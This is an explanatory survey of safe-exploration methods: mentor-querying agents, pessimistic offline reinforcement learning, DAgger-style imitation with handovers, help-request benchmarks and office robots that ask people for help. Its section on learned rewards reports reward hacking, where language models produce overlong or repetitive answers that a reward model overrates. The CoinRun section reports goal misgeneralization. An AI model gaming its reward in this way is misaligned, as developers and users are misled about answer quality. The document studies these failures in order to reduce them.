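The most important difference is what the designers have to know in advance. Kosoy's agent needs a list that includes the true environment and an accurate description of the mentor. With such a list, it may need to ask very few questions, because one answer may rule out many hypotheses about every state at once. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same state twice. They also write that Kosoy's bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states, but the bound in Kosoy's paper depends on the number of hypotheses and has no explicit term for the number of states.

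Their own agents don't compute a posterior, but they still require heavy computation. The 2024 version of Hedge may need up to (41/δ)^d candidate policies, where d is the VC dimension and δ is how closely the candidates must approximate the full class. For n = 1 and a million steps, δ is 0.0001, so the bound is 410,000 policies when d = 1 and more than 10²⁸ when d = 5.

Kosoy also makes stronger assumptions about the mentor and gives a stronger guarantee. In the lever example, Kosoy's agent ends up earning twice as much as the mentor. The agents of Plaut and colleagues learn only to imitate, so if the mentor tossed a coin between two safe levers, they would succeed by matching the mentor's average of 0.5. Plaut and colleagues' theorems still apply if the mentor sometimes does something dangerous, but the agent may then be about as dangerous as the mentor.

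*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to Bayesian agents, with a prior broad enough to avoid Kosoy's finite list. The agent hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky, and its regret is sublinear relative to its best mentor. It also has a safety guarantee similar to Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, but a version that a computer could run is still future work.

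All of these agents need somebody available to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only abstain. For agents with a mentor, Plaut and colleagues expect that prerecorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

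## Offline reinforcement learning: caution without anyone to ask

Some agents can learn only from prerecorded examples. A hospital may have years of records of what its doctors prescribed and how the patients fared, and a car maker may have logs of human driving. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as learning from such data without collecting more. The agent can't try a treatment to see what happens, or ask the doctors what they would do.

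### Why rarely tried actions look best

Estimating each action's value from the records and picking the highest is the obvious method, but it can fail when the records contain few examples of an action, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. In medical terms, suppose one treatment always scores 0.5, while each of the others scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If only one patient in the records received one of the inferior treatments and recovered, that treatment has a perfect average and the agent picks it. They prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there are problems where this method loses almost 0.3 per decision on average, even though the best action makes up at least 10 of every 11 records.

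*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls the cause "spurious correlation". Each estimate may be right on average, but the agent picks the highest one, which is likely to be too high. Suppose 100 treatments are all worth 0, and the records contain one result for each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The best-looking treatment will appear to be worth about 2.5.

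The problem gets worse when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value as its reward plus the value of the best-looking action in the next state. One overestimate therefore raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it. An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the overrated action, as an agent that could experiment would. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms trained on fixed data from Atari games did worse than the policy that had produced the data.

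### Subtracting a penalty

The usual remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials n grows. With a penalty of 1/√n:

| | Average result | Trials | Average − 1/√n | Average + 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The pessimistic agent chooses A. B would need 19 trials to overtake A if its average stayed at 0.8. The last column shows the opposite rule, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard strategy for agents that can experiment. An optimistic agent tries B because it knows little about B, and soon learns whether B is good.

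Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

b = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ),

where k is the number of actions and δ is the allowed chance that any estimate is off by more than its penalty. With two actions and δ at 5 per cent, b is 1.48/√n, and the lower bounds for A and B fall to 0.55 and 0.06.

A short argument shows why this works. If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

true value of the chosen action ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2b,

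where b is the penalty for the best action. If A is really the best, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.047, or about 0.09. It doesn't matter how few trials B has had. If B is the best, the limit is 1.48, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Covering one good policy

Jin and colleagues extend this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from every estimated value. With high probability,

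loss ≤ 2 × (sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet, on average).

The records need to cover what the best policy would do, but they can be sparse elsewhere. Earlier guarantees generally required good coverage of every policy, according to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025).

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in a state and how often that state and action appear together in the data. In a one-step problem with N records, the loss is at most of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best treatment appears in a tenth of 10,000 records, C* is 10 and the formula gives about 0.03. If the ratio had to account for every treatment instead of only the best one, a reckless treatment with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would raise it to 10,000,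 and the formula would give 1.

Pessimism isn't always the best use of the records. Suppose the doctors chose the best treatment 80 per cent of the time. With 100 records, copying their most common choice has an expected loss of at most about 2 in 10 billion, while √(C*/N) is 0.11. But copying fails completely if the doctors were usually wrong. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty is optimal in both cases, at least with only one kind of patient.

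These theorems also assume that results depend only on the recorded state and action. Hospital records can easily violate this assumption. If doctors gave a harsh drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the drug will look better than it is. A thousand such records would shrink the penalty without removing the error.

### Conservative Q-learning

Counting trials is impractical when states are camera images or long medical histories, because hardly any state occurs twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead build pessimism into training. A neural network learns values that minimize

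α × (average value of the actions the agent favors − average value of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error on the records).

The first term lowers the value of any action that the agent would take more often than it appears in the records. The second term is ordinary training. If an action never appears in the records, no data counteracts the first term's reduction.

In a one-step problem, the method values an action at its recorded average minus α(m/f − 1), where m is how often the agent would choose the action and f is the action's share of the records. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose A or B from the table above. With α = 0.01, A's value rises slightly to 0.605 and B's falls to −0.445. If α were below 0.0016, B would stay ahead. As A's increase shows, the method can overrate common actions, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it underestimates the value of the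 policy as a whole when α is large enough.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared predicted and actual values on a simulated hopping robot. Conservative Q-learning's prediction was 7 too low. Another common safeguard is to train several value networks and trust the lowest estimate. Its prediction was 26 trillion too high with two networks and 885,000 too high with 20.

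The method did best on mixed data. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it scored 91 with a walking robot when the data came partly from an expert and partly from random actions. No other method tested scored above 3. With purely expert data for the hopping robot, it scored 110 and simple copying scored 109, which fits the theory that copying is hard to beat when the data is good. It was the only method to beat copying on human demonstrations with a robotic hand, but it scored less than 1 on one of those tasks.

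More recently, in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to make the method less pessimistic by using several consecutive recorded steps for each update. They report less underestimation and better results on the same benchmark.

### MOReL

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimism to a model of the environment. It trains four neural networks to predict what each action leads to. If any two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the action counts as unknown. In the model, every unknown action leads to a state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a penalty at every step. The agent then plans in this model.

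If the delivery robot's networks disagree about the untested footbridge, it plans as though crossing leads to HALT and chooses the road. But the robot may still accept some risk of HALT for a large enough reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the robot plans about 100 steps ahead, HALT is worth about −100. A route worth 100 if it avoids HALT, but with a 20 per cent risk of an unknown action at the start, is worth about 60 on average, so the robot would prefer it to a safe route worth 50.

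Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model is approximately a lower bound on its real value. In this example, if the best policy would first take an unknown action after T steps, the loss that remains with enough data is at most 200 × 0.99^T, which is 1.3 for T = 500 but 181 for T = 10. They also prove that no offline method can avoid this problem entirely. If the best policy spends 0.2 per cent of its time on unrecorded actions, any method can lose about 1.1 in the worst case, however many records it has.

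In tests on simulated robots, MOReL had the best average result on 12 of 20 datasets, against 5 for the next best method. Planning without the HALT state did about as well as some earlier methods at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. Data quality mattered a great deal, with a simulated cheetah scoring 6,028 on data from a partly trained policy and 2,698 on data from an untrained one.

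Disagreement between networks was a useful warning in MOReL, although in Kumar and colleagues' test even the lowest estimate from 20 value networks was wildly wrong. Errors in value estimates compound because each estimate depends on others, while MOReL's networks learn from recorded outcomes. MOReL's networks can still agree on a wrong prediction, as Hubinger warned about networks from the same training process. Researchers could check the finished policies in a simulator, but a hospital would have to test them on patients.

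### Robust decision processes

Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the standard theory of worst-case planning in 2005. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer supplies an uncertainty set, which contains all the rewards r and transition probabilities p that might be correct. The value of a state s then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

v(s) = max over actions of [ min over the uncertainty set of ( r + γ · Σ p(s′) · v(s′) ) ],

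where s′ is the next state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards.

Suppose recovery is worth 10 and continued illness 2, with no discounting. A new drug cures an estimated 80 per cent of patients, but the true figure could be from 60 to 95 per cent. An old drug cures 75 per cent, give or take 5 points. The new drug has the higher estimated value, 8.4 against 8, but the old one has the better worst case, 7.6 against 6.8. The lower confidence bound also compares worst cases, using a range around each average as its uncertainty set.

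To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that every round multiplies the maximum error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its starting value.

This works only if the worst case in one state can be chosen independently of the worst case in another, an assumption called rectangularity. Suppose a ferry is on time with probability x going out and 1 − x coming back, where x depends on the wind and is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the wind stays the same, the ferry makes one punctual crossing per round trip on average. A rectangular set allows x to be 0.1 going out and 0.9 coming back, so the worst case is an average of only 0.2 punctual crossings. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*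 (2023) explains that planners accept this assumption, along with a condition on the shape of the set, because it lets them compute an optimal policy in a reasonable time.

A weaker version, s-rectangularity, allows the actions in a single state to share a worst case. If exactly one of two drugs works and nobody knows which, either drug may be useless, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees a 50 per cent chance of a cure.

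The harder problem is choosing the uncertainty set. If the set leaves out the true model, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, almost every action looks terrible. Kumar and colleagues write that robust decision processes tend to be highly conservative in offline learning. Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its set from its posterior instead, but someone still has to choose the prior and the cut-off β.

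### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They often collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this can produce repetitive or overly long answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't. This is called reward hacking, and it happens because the reward model was trained on only some kinds of answers and the language model learns to produce ones it overrates.

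Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a range of plausible scores r, and training on

pessimistic score = −β · ln( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where β is the strength of the usual penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose four reward models give one answer 6 each, and give another 9, 9, 9 and 1. The second has the higher mean, 7. Its pessimistic score is 6.9 with β = 100, 6.3 with β = 10 and 2.4 with β = 1, so only in the last case does the first answer win. The formula approaches the plain mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is near 0. In between, it is roughly the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that three existing ways of combining reward models are special cases or approximations of it.

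*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. This is closer to Kumar and colleagues' approach of staying near the data.

Caution in one stage of training can backfire in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models that had stayed closer to a reference model during offline training suffered more from reward hacking when training continued with new answers. The paper suggests that cautious training made the models' answers less varied, so later training had fewer real improvements to find and quickly exploited the reward model's errors instead. The experiments used one family of models, so the result may not hold generally.

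Some researchers doubt that offline agents need explicit pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes a neutral Bayesian approach that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. In the footbridge example, a neutral agent would cross the bridge despite the risk of a collapse. That may be sensible if the agent can replace a broken robot, but not if it can't recover from the collapse.

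### No means of finding out

Offline agents are pessimistic much as Cohen and Hutter's agent is. The doctors in the hospital records are also a little like mentors who gave all their answers in advance. But they answered the questions their own patients raised, which may not be the ones the agent needs to ask.

Suppose action B really succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The offline agent still chooses A for every patient, which leads to 20 more failures per 100 patients than choosing B would. Adding its own results to the records would not help, because they would all be about A. An agent with a mentor who knew about B could correct this mistake by asking once.

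MOReL's HALT state exists only in the model used for planning, so the finished policy doesn't stop in unfamiliar situations either. If a patient arrives with a condition unlike any in the records, the policy still picks a treatment. The same disagreement test could run then and trigger a referral to a doctor, but Kidambi and colleagues use it only during training.

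## Imitation learners that hand control to an expert

Learning from recordings is risky even when the agent only has to copy what they show. Suppose a developer films a careful driver and trains a neural network to imitate her steering. She keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to return from the edge of the road. When the network makes a small mistake, the car drifts into positions that are missing from the training data. The network is likely to make more mistakes there, causing the car to drift further.

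Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the mentor gets into, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that over T steps, the network's total cost can exceed the mentor's by up to εT².

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, this limit is 100, the same as being wrong at every step. That is a little high, since a car that never recovered from its first mistake would spend an average of 37 steps out of 100 off course, or 114 out of 200. A car that recovered from each mistake immediately would average only 1 step in 100 off course.

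Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets advice about the situations the learner actually reaches. First the mentor drives, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the mentor labels every situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Up to a constant, the guarantee is now

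extra cost ≤ u · T · ε,

where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the mentor takes over straight afterwards.

This is because we can go from the mentor driving the whole way to the learner driving the whole way in T changes. The first change gives the learner the first step and leaves the mentor the rest, the second gives the learner the first two steps, and so on. Each change adds at most u, and only if the learner's action at the new step differs from the mentor's, which happens with an average probability of ε.

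With the same error rate and 100 steps, the limit falls from 100 to 1 if u is 1, and to 5 if u is 5. DAgger helps with mistakes that the mentor could put right, but not with traps, where one mistake, like driving off a cliff, can ruin everything that follows. In that case u is about 100 and the limit is no better than before.

The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because it assumes the same ε for both methods. A learner that must handle the verge as well as the middle of the lane has more to learn, so its error rate may be higher. The guarantee covers the best policy produced during training, but it doesn't limit crashes along the way. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm.

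### Who decides when to hand over

DAgger's mentor must label every situation, including routine ones, and say how she would steer a car that isn't responding to her. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *ThriftyDAgger* that people who can't act and see what happens struggle to judge the right action in situations they would never have got into themselves. Methods developed after DAgger therefore let the mentor take control for a while and use her actions as training data.

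The idea of a learner with a teacher on call is older than DAgger. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, combined advice from an automated teacher of moderate skill with learning from reward, and concluded that too much advice could hold the learner back. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, blended the two sources of control:

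action = k × (learner's action) + (1 − k) × (mentor's action).

They point out that a learner that controlled k could set it near 0 whenever it needed help, as in the earlier ASK FOR HELP method. In their own test, a simulated ship had to cross a current to reach a goal. The mentor, a simple program that always steered straight for the goal, took 1,111 seconds, while the fastest route took 537. Each trip through a region raised k there by about 0.02, so the learner had full control there after about 50 trips. In regions it rarely visited, k slowly fell again. Because the learner also learned from reward, it eventually found faster routes than the mentor's.

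Counting visits works for a ship's position on a map but not for camera images, so DAgger's successors needed other triggers:

| Method | What triggers the handover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The mentor sees a problem and takes over | She has to watch all the time |
| SafeDAgger | A prediction that the robot's action differs too much from the mentor's | A big difference may be harmless in open space, and a small one serious when gripping an object |
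| LazyDAgger | The same prediction, with a stricter test for returning control | The same |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement among several networks | Some familiar situations are still difficult |
| ThriftyDAgger | Unfamiliarity, or a high estimated risk of failure | The robot needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded |

HG-DAgger is "human-gated", and the others are "robot-gated".

### ThriftyDAgger

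Hoque and colleagues' robot measures unfamiliarity by how much several networks' predictions of the next action differ. It estimates risk with another network, which predicts from past attempts how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state. The risk estimate is for bottlenecks, such as lowering a ring onto a peg, that the robot may get wrong even after seeing them many times.

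The designers choose a target rate, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that this share of all the states the robot has visited exceeds it. Either test can trigger a handover, so the total can be higher than the target. In one experiment, unfamiliarity triggered handovers at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, nearly 2 per cent altogether. The robot takes control back only when its action is close to the mentor's and its estimated risk is below the median. This stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

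A target rate is easy to set, but it doesn't account for the stakes. The calculation in the first section implies that a robot should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm, so a person has to weigh the potential harm and set the percentage by hand.

Hoque and colleagues first tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger, and 24 for both SafeDAgger and plain copying. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from ThriftyDAgger reduced the number of successes to 49.

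Hoque and colleagues take the comparison with HG-DAgger as evidence that the robot can pick moments for help that are as informative as the ones a person would pick. That may be true, but ThriftyDAgger's mentor also gave more help, averaging 44 actions per successful training attempt against 20 for HG-DAgger, and the extra examples could explain some of the difference.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. Between requests for help, they played a memory game that involved finding pairs of matching cards. With HG-DAgger they didn't play the game, because they had to watch the robots continuously.

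| | Handovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than those using the next best method, and the participants found 58 per cent more pairs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a mentor as the number of handovers multiplied by the time each switch takes plus the number of actions that follow it. If a switch takes as long as 10 actions, the burden is 258 for ThriftyDAgger and 455 for SafeDAgger. Participants found SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger. The study was small and used one simulated task, but the differences are large. In a separate test, a real surgical robot with help available routed a cable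 around pegs in all 15 attempts.

Human gating is nevertheless still used. *DeMaVLA* (2026) trains a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions, and uses a version of HG-DAgger to teach it to fold clothes. A person watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble, and guides it back to a state from which it can continue. Only these corrections go into the new training data. The paper treats the intervention rate as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more corrections. The rate is a reasonable sign as long as the person stays alert, since an inattentive supervisor would also intervene less.

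### Can a network tell when it is out of its depth?

A robot that decides when to ask for help needs some signal that it might be wrong. The easiest to obtain is the probability that its network gives its preferred action. The network computes a score for every action and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "left" scores 4 and "right" scores 1, left gets 95 per cent. Under distribution shift, when the robot meets situations unlike those in its training, an input can produce more extreme scores than any training example did. If such an input doubles both scores, left gets 99.8 per cent, even though the network's training data is less relevant to the situation. The probabilities also cover only the listed actions, so they can't indicate that none of them fits.

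Disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks is another signal, and MOReL uses this signal during planning. If five networks propose steering angles of −20, −5, 0, 10 and 15 degrees, the variance is 150 and the car should ask for help. If they propose 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4 and the car can continue without asking.

But all five networks can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the lane always ran parallel to the kerb in training, and they all learned to follow the kerb. When roadworks move the lane and the right angle is −10 degrees, they will still agree on 10. Hubinger warned about this kind of shared error.

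Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Dropout sampling approximates the same method with only one trained network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the answer, and repeats this with other selections. A wide spread of answers suggests uncertainty. However, the answers all come from the same network, so they are likely to share its mistakes. The spread also depends on how many units the designer chooses to switch off.

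Density and novelty scores are computed from the input instead of the answer. A density score estimates how common similar inputs were in training. Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, trains a network to place all training inputs close to a central point, and scores a new input by its distance from that point. Such a score can flag an input even when five networks agree on the answer. But it doesn't separate differences that matter from those that don't. A bright new billboard may raise the score a lot despite being irrelevant, while a distant stop sign fills only a few pixels and hardly changes it. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees require a measure of distance without this flaw.

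Designers can calibrate any of these signals on past cases, for instance to produce a set of options that usually includes the right one, but the calibration may fail when conditions change.

### The coin that moved

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several of these signals in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training, but it could be anywhere in the test levels. The agent had learned to run to the right, so it would jump over a coin in the middle of the level and keep going. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that leads to the intended behavior in training but not later. The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels.

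Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, and tried five measures of confidence. All five improved the results. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

They set the thresholds using the agent's confidence during training. If confidence had been below some value on 20 per cent of training steps, for example, they used that value as a threshold. Although the test levels had changed in the one way that mattered, the agent also asked on about 20 per cent of steps there, so its confidence was no lower overall.

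Asking at random did significantly better than all five measures of confidence, and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that asks at random is likely to ask early. An agent that asks on a random 10 per cent of steps has an 88 per cent chance of asking at least once in the first 20 steps, while the mentor can still direct it to the coin.

To see how much better the agent could do, they trained two rules for when to ask for help, using the test levels themselves, which a real designer could not do. The first rule, which took the screen as input, asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which took only the agent's internal representation of the screen, asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Both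 rules did far better than asking at random, but the second rule's input seems to have contained no information about the coin.

That makes sense, because the agent never needed to notice the coin in training. It also means that no measure of the agent's confidence could have reacted to the coin's new position. Trinh and colleagues studied only one game and one training algorithm, so other agents may represent more of their surroundings. But an agent that ignores something in training is unlikely to ask about it later.

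### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), contains 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test versions are harder or less familiar than the training versions. For example, one puzzle grows from 5 by 5 squares to 8 by 8, and the robot arm tasks use new shapes and colour combinations.

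At each step, a rule decides whether the agent or the mentor acts. The agent never meets the mentor in training. The mentors are also programs, and the rule sees nothing of how they make decisions. For every step under the mentor's control, the agent loses

α × (mentor's average reward per step).

Suppose the mentor earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. With α = 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points, so leaving the whole game to the mentor earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. With α = 1, it earns 0. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for six values of α into a single score.

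The agent has never worked with the mentor, so it can't learn by trial how readily to ask for help. Danesh and colleagues therefore tune the threshold for asking on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent standing in for the learner and the fully trained agent standing in for the mentor. They then use the best-performing threshold in the real test. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, ahead of always asking, never asking, and tossing a coin at every step. The tuning requires some advance knowledge of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions. Danesh and colleagues also left out several environments where they could not produce a suitably weak copy, so the remaining 19 may favour their approach.

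They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 individual rules. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study. Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with default settings, so a better-tuned version might do as well as the confidence measures.

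Danesh and colleagues trained an ideal rule by reinforcement learning, directly on the test tasks and with the real mentor. They considered using human judges instead, but argue that people find it hard to tell when an AI agent needs help. Ordinary methods came close to the ideal in three environments. In one of these, the agent has to get past deadly lava, which they suggest creates a clear boundary between confident and uncertain moves. The robot arm was much harder. When packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while even the weakest version of the ideal rule scored 0.83, 14 per cent higher. On the other four tasks, the ideal rule's minimum lead ranged from 21 to 40 per cent.

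Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing one part of each method at a time. Choosing thresholds on the real test instead of in rehearsal made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal seems to work. Replacing the simple threshold with a neural network trained on the test tasks greatly improved results in 10 environments. They conclude that a single threshold is too crude and that researchers should look for more complex rules.

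This does not quite follow, because the replacement rule was not only more complex but had also been trained on the test tasks with the mentor, and either advantage could explain the improvement. A complex rule trained only on the old tasks might do no better than a threshold. In 15 environments, ideal rules given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. As in CoinRun, the agents' own features seem to leave out much of the information a good rule for asking for help would use.

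### Checks from outside the policy

One way around an agent's blind spots is to have a separate model judge its progress. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how far a robot has got with its task, and calls a person when a rule based on progress over two timescales indicates trouble. The estimate does not depend on what the robot's own network represents. In CoinRun, a separate model that recognized coins could have detected that the agent was running away from one. The model may also misjudge an unfamiliar task, but because the robot learns from the person's corrections, a bad estimate leads only to a badly timed request for help and does not teach the robot a wrong action.

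*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the learner recordings in advance of the mentor's situations and actions in the old environment, but only of the situations in the new one. A trading program, for example, might see current market prices without seeing what the best traders are buying. The learner must rarely stop in the old environment (completeness), and when it acts in the new one, it must perform as well as the mentor (soundness). The difficulty is achieving both, since a policy that always stops is trivially sound and one that never stops is trivially complete. The approach also assumes that stopping is safe, which is more often true for a trading program than for a car on a motorway.

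*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an ensemble meant to recover without a mentor when a sensor fails or drifts. The ensemble combines its members' answers and then trains on the result as if a mentor had supplied it. The method assumes that members affected by the bad sensor will have high uncertainty. In simulated control tasks, it worked only if random parts of the sensor data had been hidden from the members. Ensembles whose members received all the data failed to recover, presumably because the fault misled every member in the same way. If most members are confident and wrong, training on their consensus will entrench the mistake. The method can also train on a mentor's action instead, which would correct the mistake.

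## Robots that ask people for help

ThriftyDAgger's mentors had agreed to wait for a robot to ask for help, but a robot in an office corridor first has to find someone to ask, and that person probably has other work to do.

### CoBots

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots delivered messages, carried objects and escorted visitors around office buildings. They could find their own way but had no arms, so they couldn't pick anything up or press a lift button. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) proposed that people should help with whatever the robots could not do themselves. A CoBot outside a lift needs somebody to press the button even though it is usually certain about what should happen next, so a better measure of its own confidence would make no difference.

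The robots planned for this before setting off, as Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) explain in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*. Their map was a network of places joined by paths. Each path had a weight based on its length, the travel time, whether the robot could manage it alone, and the inconvenience to people nearby. The robot found the route with the lowest total weight and marked the places where it would need help. A lift journey had three such places. Outside the lift, the robot asked someone to press the call button, say which lift was coming and hold the door. Inside, it asked someone to press the button for its floor, and on arrival it needed someone to confirm the floor. Helpers lost little time because they were taking the lift anyway.

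If someone named the wrong floor, the robot recognized the mistake from its surroundings after leaving the lift, planned a new route and asked for help again. A wrong answer therefore only delayed the robot. Friday, the office assistant, had no such check on what its user told it.

Often nobody was at the lift. The robot could wait or fetch someone from an office, which was usually quicker but interrupted that person's work. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people what they would prefer. Most thought the robot should try the lift first, and most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help. If they found nobody else at the lift, 69 per cent would help again within eight hours, but only 47 per cent would if someone else had turned up in the meantime and made their trip unnecessary.

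Rosenthal and Veloso used these answers to decide which office the robot should try. In slightly simplified form, the expected cost of trying an office is

T + a · [ I + w · (R + u·U + (1 − e)·F) + (1 − w)·N ] + (1 − a)·N.

T is the cost of getting to the office, a is the chance that someone is in, I is the cost of interrupting them, and w is the chance that they agree. R is the cost of their walk to the lift, u is the chance that someone else is already at the lift, and U is the cost of a wasted trip. e is the chance that the helper succeeds, F is the cost of failure, and N is the cost of trying elsewhere.

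Suppose two offices are occupied, N is 10, and the terms for wasted trips and failures are negligible. The nearer office is 1 unit away, but its occupant is busy, so I is 3 and w is 0.5. The other is 2 units away, with I = 1 and w = 0.9. The expected cost is 1 + 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 for the nearer office and 2 + 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.8 for the farther one, so the robot should go to the farther one.

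The robot also needs estimates of these probabilities. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) presents an algorithm that learns how available and accurate people are while the robot does its tasks.

To decide how long the robot should wait at the lift before trying an office, Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a rule from the problem of whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how often you will ski. The robot waits for as long as fetching someone is expected to take, then goes to fetch them. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot should need no more than about six minutes in total, however rarely people use the lift.

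If people arrive at random, once every five minutes on average, there is a 45 per cent chance that someone will come within those three minutes. If they arrive every ten minutes on average, the chance is 26 per cent. These figures roughly match Rosenthal and Veloso's simulations, where waiting first halved the number of offices the robot visited when people arrived every five minutes, and cut it by 20 per cent when they arrived every ten.

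In the building itself, a CoBot that simply waited at the lift completed 66 tasks on more than one floor and found help after an average of one minute. Help came much faster than expected because people were curious and often followed the robot. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tested the new method, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone. They compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes they expected from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds don't include the trip to an office.

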